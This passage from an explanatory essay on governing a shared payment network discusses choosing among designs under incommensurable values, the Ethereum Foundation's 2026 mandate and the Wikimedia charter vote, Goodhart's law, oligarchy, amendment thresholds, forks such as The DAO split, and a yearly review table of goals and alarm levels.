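If every member would rather have any of the three designs than none, all three are eligible. Each is some group's favourite, so none drops out. Gaus then left the choice to history and habit. Once most people follow one eligible rule, the others have good reason to join them. This helps explain why a shop might go along with P after most services have installed it, but it doesn't help the members decide which design to install first, and it may reward whichever group moves fastest.

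The result changes if some members would rather have no common design than their last choice.

| What members rank below having no common design | Eligible designs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | D, P and E |
| Small services: E | D and P |
| Small services: E; clinics: D | P |
| Small services: E; clinics: D; shops: P | None |

Much therefore depends on how bad it would be for each member to have no agreement. A shop that can easily go back to bank cards has more power to refuse than a charity whose clients have no bank accounts. Members could also disagree about what would happen without an agreement, since they might keep the network's present design rather than be left with nothing.

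Under Gaus's test, one person with a sufficient reason can block a design, whereas the veto core requires a group of a certain size. Gaus limited this power by asking what people would have reason to accept after a reasonable amount of good thinking, rather than what they say. This prevents a shop from getting a better deal by bluffing, but somebody has to judge whether an objection reflects good thinking, and the objector is unlikely to find that judgement easier to accept than a vote.

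### When privacy and efficiency share no scale

Disagreement can remain even if everybody reasons well, because values may have no common measure. Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that people pursue many genuine goods, that these can conflict, and that choosing one may mean losing another permanently. He distrusted promises that they could finally be reconciled, because such promises had so often been used to justify sacrificing people. Berlin did not think that all values were a matter of taste. Privacy and low prices, for example, are both worth having, so it hurts to give up either.

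Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) gives a test for whether two options are equally good. Suppose a careful member cannot say that either P or E is better. If the two were exactly equal, cutting E's fee by one cent would make E better. If the member still cannot rank them after the cut, they were not equal. Raz called such options incommensurable and thought that reason permits people to choose either.

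Ruth Chang agrees that two options can be unequal without either being better, but thinks people can still compare them. She calls this relation parity. Her argument starts with a version of E so slow and expensive that P is clearly better, then improves it in tiny steps until it becomes the real E. She finds it implausible that a single tiny step could make two comparable designs incomparable. John Broome suggests instead that it is often vague which option is better, just as it can be vague whether a man is bald.

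On any of these views, the members can still reason about much of the choice. They can reject a design that is worse on every value or that crosses an agreed limit. They can also avoid a series of switches that leaves them worse off. Suppose the network uses the version of E with the lower fee. It switches to P, which nobody can show to be worse, and later to the original E, which nobody can show to be worse than P. Each switch seemed reasonable, but the network has lost the one-cent saving and gained nothing. To avoid this, the members have to remember why they made their earlier choices and count those choices as reasons.

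Chang also argues that people can create a new reason for choosing an option by committing themselves to it. The members could decide to be a network that puts patients first, and later choices about records or fees would follow from that. The shops could fairly reply that they made no such commitment. To justify P to them honestly, the network could say that P respects the agreed limits, that no available design serves everyone's values better, and that it will use part of its budget to reduce the shops' costs, without claiming that P is better than E on some hidden scale.

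The members could also draw lots. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on AI that draws on Broome's theory of fairness, argues for respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength, and gives chance a role. A draw might give D a 40% chance, P 35% and E 25%, matching the share of members who want each most, so that every group has a real chance. But these figures measure the size of the groups, not the strength of their claims, and patients may think it wrong to stake their secrets on a draw.

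*Ethics of Decentralized Social Technologies*, a paper from Harvard's Ash Center on blockchain projects and the fediverse, recommends a "pragmatic, democratic, and pluralist approach". Its framework of "prudent vigilance" encourages bold experiments with new institutions, within guardrails that protect democracy, freedom and pluralism. This suits members who cannot agree in theory about how much privacy is worth, since they could run a trial to measure how much fraud P permits and how long its payments take. The guardrails still need their own justification, because not everyone puts those three values first. Trials are also not neutral between the designs, as the network can drop P after trying it, but after trying D or E it cannot take back what members and operators have already seen.

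## Adopting the goals and keeping the system to them

After the members of the example network choose design P and explain the choice to the shops, they still have to adopt its goals formally and make sure the network keeps to them. A steward can declare a system's goals, as the organisation behind much of Ethereum's development did in 2026, or the members can ratify them, as the volunteers who write Wikipedia tried to do in 2024.

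### A steward declares the goals

The Ethereum Foundation is a Swiss non-profit that funds research on the Ethereum blockchain and helps coordinate upgrades. It does not own Ethereum and cannot make anyone run its software. On 13 March 2026 the Ethereum Foundation (2026) published a mandate based on the principle that users should have the final say over their identities, assets, actions and software agents.

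The Foundation's Board issued the mandate. In its announcement, *The Promise of Ethereum* (2026), the Board thanked four named advisers and "countless others" for their feedback, but mentioned no vote by developers, operators or users. The Board wrote the mandate mainly for the Foundation and said that it "imposes no obligation on anyone else".

The mandate commits the Foundation to protecting four properties:

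- censorship resistance: nobody can selectively shut out valid uses;
- open source: anyone can inspect, copy and change the code;
- privacy: nobody exposes users' data more than necessary or against their interests;
- security: software does what it claims to do and nothing else.

The Foundation calls these four properties an "indivisible whole" and treats them as constraints that it may not trade away for convenience. When two credible designs compete, it will back the one that gives nobody leverage over users, even if the other would be ready sooner. This rule settles most conflicts between the four properties and speed, but not conflicts among the four. For example, building privacy into Ethereum itself would protect people better than adding it in separate apps, because each user would be hidden among more people. But it would also add code, and the Foundation regards complicated code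 as a security risk because it can contain more bugs and fewer people can check it. The Foundation is especially cautious about changes to the core protocol, but it still has to judge in each case how much extra code to accept for privacy.

The Board also says it believes "a critical mass of people" share its views, but it offers no survey or vote as evidence. A body that binds only itself doesn't need such evidence, but the Foundation pays for much of the work on Ethereum's core, so its priorities affect people who never agreed to them.

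The Foundation plans to address that worry by becoming dispensable. Under what it calls the walkaway test, Ethereum should keep working and developing even if the Foundation and today's core developers disappeared. The Foundation intends to take on only critical tasks that nobody else will do reliably, and to hand each one over once somebody can. It admits that several earlier attempts to create alternative stewards died out. The mandate sets no timetable or measure for this plan, so outsiders can't tell whether it is on track.

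Some of the people the mandate did bind objected to it. *Ethereum Foundation sued for firing employee who opposed 'suicide pledge'* (Tomlin, 2026) reports the allegations in a former employee's lawsuit. According to the filing, 79 employees voted to remove from the draft a mock software licence that included a pledge of suicide for breaking its terms, but the Board kept it. The filing also alleges that an executive director told staff that anyone who did not commit to the mandate would be considered to have resigned. In reply, 53 staff members allegedly signed a letter refusing to affirm it "under coercion" and stating that they had not resigned.

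This is one side's account, and the Foundation did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Russo and yyc trader (2026) reported in *The EF Can't Be Credibly Neutral While Playing Favorites* that rumours of a compulsory pledge were already circulating in March, but the rumours may have come from the same people. An employer can require staff to work towards its goals, but if this account is accurate, the Board made its staff's support for those goals harder to measure, because people may have endorsed them only to keep their jobs.

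In June the Foundation cut its staff by 54 people, about a fifth, and organised its work into five areas. *The EF's new structure* (2026) presents the changes as part of carrying out the mandate and the Foundation's policy on managing its funds. Kim (2026) attributes them to cost and sees no change of mission, and Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Cuts 20% of Staff and 40% of Budget* also reports a large cut in spending. The timing of the cuts is therefore poor evidence that the Foundation was removing dissenters. The smaller staff is equally poor evidence of progress towards the walkaway test, because cutting costs also shrinks an organisation, whether or not anyone else has taken over its work.

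### Members vote on a charter

Wikipedia's volunteers write its articles, while the Wikimedia Foundation raises and holds the money. In *Wikimedia community votes to ratify Movement Charter; Wikimedia Foundation opposes ratification*, Bri, Bluerasberry and Kolbe (2024) put the Foundation's assets at $250 million and describe growing disagreement over how to spend its money. A proposed Movement Charter was meant to settle who decides what, and would have created a Global Council to share some of the Foundation's responsibilities.

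In *Movement Charter/Supplementary Document/Ratification Methodology*, the committee that drafted the charter gave three bodies a vote. The official results appear in a mailing list message from a volunteer called The Land.

| Voting body | What it took to approve | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Individual volunteers | 55% in favour, with at least 2% of 117,275 eligible people voting | 1,710 for, 623 against (73.3%) |
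| Affiliates, such as national chapters, with one vote each | 55% in favour, with at least half of them voting | 93 for, 18 against (83.8%) |
| The Foundation's Board of Trustees | More than half | Against |

The charter failed because the Board rejected it. Tymkiv (2024), the Board's chair, gave its reasons in *Wikimedia Foundation Board resolution and vote on the proposed Movement Charter*. The internet had changed since 2018, when the wider strategy process that recommended a charter began, regulation was increasing, and income was growing more slowly. The Board preferred three limited experiments to adopting the whole text.

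One trustee called the charter a "power grab by the affiliates" and objected to the low quorum. Turnout was just above the minimum, with 2,451 voters when 2,346 were required, and only about 1.5% of eligible voters voted yes. But the Board's own elections involve similar numbers of voters. According to The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, one winner of a Board seat in 2025 had 2,258 preferences. If so few voters can choose a trustee, it is hard to argue that low turnout alone made the charter vote worthless.

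Supporters also complained about the timing. The Board published its decision on 11 July, after voting had closed, as the rules required. But on 21 June, four days before voting began, the trustees who acted as liaisons to the drafting committee had published their advice against ratifying. Wikimedia Australia argued that people could reasonably take this as an announcement of how the Board would vote, though nobody can say how many votes the advice changed.

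The larger difficulty was that the charter would have taken power from the Board, which had a veto. The Board may have had good reasons for refusing, but it also had an interest in doing so. Leaving the Board out would not have helped much, because a charter about spending has little effect unless it includes the body that holds the money.

The experiments have since given volunteers some of what the charter promised. A Product and Technology Advisory Council began work in October 2024 and chose editing on mobile phones as a priority. A grants committee started a two-year trial in August 2025. The Wikimedia Foundation (2025) lets the committee make policy for one large fund, but only advise on how to divide the overall grants budget. In July 2026 the committee published a draft strategy for consultation, which it presented in *GRDC Workshop* (2026). Two years after the vote, volunteers have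 more influence over the details of spending, but there is still no Global Council.

Declaring goals is quicker than ratifying them. The Ethereum Foundation's staff received a draft in February, and the Board published the mandate in March. Wikimedia's charter went to a vote about six years after the strategy process that recommended it began, and it failed. But the Ethereum Foundation could bind only itself. The example network needs rules that bind all 100 members, so the members should ratify those rules. They could avoid Wikimedia's worst problem by requiring anyone with a veto to submit written objections while the drafters can still change the text. A steward could then declare how it will carry out the goals, without deciding what they are.

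### When people learn to meet the target

Adopted goals can fail even if nobody votes to abandon them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The measure and the goal move together at first, but people who need to improve the measure can find ways to do so without serving the goal.

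Suppose the network requires 95% of payments to arrive within ten seconds. If it handles four million payments a year, 200,000 of them could each take an hour without breaking the rule. If those mostly came from a few rural clinics with bad connections, the network would meet its target while failing those clinics' patients every day.

A service could also cheat by cancelling each slow payment after nine seconds and asking the customer to try again, so that the records showed a quick failure and a quick success.

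People may be gaming a target if it improves but other measures that should improve with it, such as complaints or the number of people who give up and pay in cash, do not. Decentralisation scores need the same check, because a count of names can overstate the number of independent parties, as it did for the Solana blockchain, even if nobody is gaming the score.

The network could time payments from the customer's first attempt, publish the figure for the worst-served group beside the overall one, and make test payments that services cannot recognise as tests. The Ethereum Foundation's mandate has a broader safeguard, which requires staff to reject a proposal that satisfies the four properties on a narrow reading but creates a chokepoint somewhere else. This is sensible, but someone has to decide what counts as a chokepoint, and here the Foundation itself does.

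### When control drifts back to a few operators

Control can return to a few operators through choices that are each reasonable. A small service saves money by renting from the largest cloud company, and customers go where their friends already are. The market for assembling Ethereum's blocks became concentrated after a reform meant to protect small participants, and it was still highly concentrated in December 2025.

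The members can watch for drift by tracking the smallest number of parties that could control each function, including functions the rules don't mention, such as hosting. Whether that number is falling matters as much as its current level, because bringing in new operators takes time. In Design P, it initially takes at least 20 members to control the record, and the agreed minimum is 10. If the number falls by three a year and new operators take two years to bring in, the members have to act when it reaches 16. If they wait until it reaches 10, it will fall to 4 before the new operators start work.

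They should also test the alternatives to the large operators. The Ethereum Foundation wants a "zero option", a workable route without an intermediary wherever people now depend on one. If nobody uses such a route, it can stop working without anyone noticing. One member could send a few payments a month without using the largest operators and publish how long they took and what they cost.

### When funders decide

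A steward can keep its formal independence while its work follows the interests of whoever pays for it. Funders rarely need to give orders, since staff can guess which projects will keep the money coming. One sign of this risk is a large share of income from a single source. In 2025 the finance chief of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told a US court that about 85% of Firefox's revenue came from Google, whose own browser competes with it. This shows that Firefox depends on Google's money, but not that Google made any decisions about it. Better evidence of capture would be that projects the funder dislikes keep losing staff or never start.

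The Ethereum Foundation's plan to shrink makes this harder to avoid. Four Pillars, a research firm, describes new organisations that are taking over some of the Foundation's roles. One of them, Ethlabs, launched in June 2026 with backing from companies that hold large reserves of ether, Ethereum's currency. Those companies may want what other users want, but they also gain from a higher ether price. So does the Foundation, which holds ether itself. Handing work to other organisations reduces dependence on the Foundation, but if the same few companies paid for all of them, those companies could still influence most of the work.

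The Python project limits a related risk by allowing no more than two of the five members of its steering council to work for the same employer. The example network could cap any one funder's share of its steward's budget, but it would have to be ready to pay the difference, or the steward would just have less money.

### When insiders rule

The sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that even organisations devoted to democracy end up under the control of a few leaders. He called this the "iron law of oligarchy". His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, of which he had been a member. A large party can't decide everything in meetings, so it appoints officials. They learn how the organisation works, control its newspapers and agenda, and become hard to replace. Most members are glad to leave the work to them. In time, the officials care more about protecting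 the organisation and their own positions than about its original aims.

Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill tested the idea on 683 wikis, websites that volunteers write together (*Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, 2014). As the wikis grew, they became less likely to appoint new administrators, and the existing administrators undid more of experienced contributors' work. Anyone could join these communities, and there was little money to fight over, so the tendency doesn't depend on salaries.

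It is not quite a law, though. Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues studied an American printers' union in the 1950s in which two permanent parties regularly replaced each other in power. Members could organise outside the leadership's control, and a leader who lost office could go back to a well-paid trade. Both conditions would help a network, which could pay for an independent newsletter and make sure its officers have jobs to return to.

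The signs of insider rule are long terms, uncontested seats, and leaders who choose their own successors or decide who may stand against them. Wikimedia showed one of these signs in 2025, when its Board removed two candidates before the community voted. The Signpost calls the removal unprecedented and reports that the Board was criticised for it. The Board may have had good grounds, but voters had no chance to weigh them and elect the candidates anyway. At the Ethereum Foundation, the Board grew to four members in July when it added one of the advisers it had thanked for help with the mandate. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) describes the Board as a "security council" that protects the "heart and soul" of the organisation. The new member serves unpaid for one year, which limits the personal gain, but the Board that guards the mandate consists largely of the people who wrote it.

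### Changing the goals without abandoning them

Some goals turn out to be mistaken, and others become outdated. The Ethereum Foundation wrote its mandate for "a thousand-year horizon" and set high standards because it expects them to slip. The Foundation asks staff to admit mistakes openly, but the mandate contains no procedure for amending it.

Jeremy Pitt, Asimina Mertzani and Josiah Ober argue in *Self-governing systems* (2025) that members govern themselves only if they have agreed to the rules and can change them. Wikimedia's volunteers can only partly change their rules, since they could approve a charter but not adopt it without the Board. The example network's customers agree to its rules only by using it and can't change them at all.

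Changing the rules has to take a larger majority than an ordinary decision, or a narrow majority could remove any limit on its power. The Debian project requires three votes in favour for each vote against before it amends its constitution. But any such threshold also lets some minority block changes. If the network requires 67 of its 100 votes, any 34 members can stop a change. The 40 small services can do that alone, and so can the 35 clinics and charities, but the 25 shops can't. If it requires 76, each of the three groups can. Changing the threshold itself has to require the same number of votes, because otherwise 51 members could lower it to 51 and then change any other rule.

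A review date makes people reconsider a rule even if nobody has the energy to challenge it. In the strictest form, the rule expires unless people renew it. Automatic expiry suits rules that grant powers better than rules that protect people. Suppose the network lets two members jointly open a payment after a fraud complaint. If that power expires after two years unless members renew it, the shops have to show that it has caught enough fraud to justify the exposure. If the ban on other access expired in the same way, a group that wanted to sell data would only have to block the renewal. The ban should therefore stay in force until members agree to change it.

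If renewal took 67 votes, the clinics could end the fraud checks by themselves, so a simple majority may be fairer for this power.

### Leaving and splitting

People who can't change a system may leave it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared leaving with complaining as ways to make an organisation improve. The threat of leaving can strengthen complaints, but actual departures can weaken them because the people who leave first are often those who would have complained most effectively. Hirschman saw this in Nigeria, where customers unhappy with the state railway moved their goods by lorry instead. The railway lost its most demanding critics and, with public money covering its losses, continued to perform badly. If the most careful clinics left the example network, the remaining patients could have less protection.

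In a fork, a whole group leaves together. The best-known case began in 2016 with The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum and held roughly a seventh of all ether. The program sent out money before it updated the account's balance. On 17 June an attacker used this flaw to withdraw the same balance repeatedly, taking about 3.6 million ether, then worth about 50 million dollars. The program's rules kept the money locked for several weeks, which gave people time to debate how to respond.

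Many people wanted to change Ethereum's records so that investors could get their ether back. Others objected that the program had run exactly as written, and that nobody could rely on Ethereum if its developers could reverse a result they disliked. In an informal poll weighted by holdings, about 87% of the vote was for the change, but the voters held only around 5% of all ether. The change took effect on 20 July. Most users and miners adopted it, and a minority kept the original record going as Ethereum Classic.

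The split let each side live under the rule it preferred, which no vote could have done. Investors recovered their money on the main branch, and people who thought a record should never change had the other branch, where it had not changed. Anyone who held ether before the split now had coins on both branches. The split did not establish which side was right, and the mandate of 2026 leaves that question open, since both sides in 2016 could have accepted its rule that people should not override the protocol's guarantees "lightly".

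The split harmed some users more than others. For some months, a payment on one branch could also be valid on the other, so people who spent coins on one could also lose their coins on the other. The smaller branch, Ethereum Classic, had much less computing power to protect it. Within about a month in the summer of 2020, attackers rewrote parts of its record three times. In the first attack, they spent more than five million dollars' worth of coins twice.

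Forks have become harder as blockchains have come to record claims on assets held outside them. A company that issues digital dollars keeps one real dollar for each, so it can't honour both copies after a fork. When Ethereum changed how it approves transactions in 2022 and some miners planned to continue the old way, Circle, a large issuer, announced that it would support only the main branch. In such a dispute, an issuer's choice could determine which branch is practical for most people to use.

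The example network would face this problem immediately, because its customers' money is in banks. The members would have to divide the money, decide which branch each customer belonged to, and agree who kept the name. Under design D, a fork would also leave two groups holding every old payment record. Design P makes splitting safer for patients, since most of the data stay on their own devices. The right to fork is still worth keeping because it limits how badly a majority can treat the rest. Before forking, though, the members should try amendment, a trial of a different rule, and an orderly departure.

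### A yearly review of the example network

Suppose the members have adopted P, with a promise to keep the shops' extra cost to two cents per sale. They could write a one-page review of it each year.

| Goal | Measure | Alarm level | Who may act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No small group controls the record | Fewest independent parties that could control it, counting members with the same owner or host as one | 16 or fewer | Any ten members can stop the largest operators from taking on new services until the members vote |
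| Payments stay private | Payments that an uninvolved party saw without a fraud complaint | One | A panel of customers can suspend the access of whoever looked |
| Fraud checks stay rare | Payments opened after a complaint, and how many proved to be fraud | More than 400 a year, or under half proved | The same panel can require a third member's approval for each opening |
| Payments are quick | Time for 95% to arrive, counted from the first attempt, overall and for the worst-served clinic | Over 10 seconds overall, or over 20 at any clinic | The engineers can add capacity but can't change who sees data |
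| Shops are not left with the bill | Extra cost per sale compared with design E | Over two cents | The budget committee can increase the shops' rebate |
| Customers can leave | Requested moves that finish within a week | Under 90% | An appeals body can order a service to hand over the account |
| The steward stays independent | Largest funder's share of its budget | Over 25% | The members can replace part of the money with a levy on themselves |
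| Leadership stays open | Contested seats, and years in office | An uncontested election, or anyone past six years | An election committee without current officers can reopen nominations |

The figures are starting points, and members should expect to adjust some of them after a year. A single case triggers the privacy alarm because privacy here is a constraint. Most of the other alarms allow some variation. Four hundred fraud checks would be one in every 10,000 payments.

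Different people act on different alarms so that nobody can both cause a problem and declare it solved. To stop emergency powers from becoming permanent, each measure ends after 60 days unless the members confirm it. Collecting the figures must not break the privacy rule, so customers' devices can split each payment time they report between two servers, as in the count of patients, and the engineers see only totals.

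Suppose the first review finds that 95% of payments arrive within eight seconds, but that patients at one rural clinic wait 25 seconds. The engineers add a server near the clinic, which cuts the wait to 18 seconds. The review also finds that the number of parties needed to control the record has fallen from 20 to 15, because several small services have moved to the same cloud company. This drop sets off the alarm, and ten members pause the largest operators' growth. The small services, who wanted decentralisation most, can pay more to move to another host, ask the other members to share the cost, or propose a lower alarm level, which would need 67 votes.
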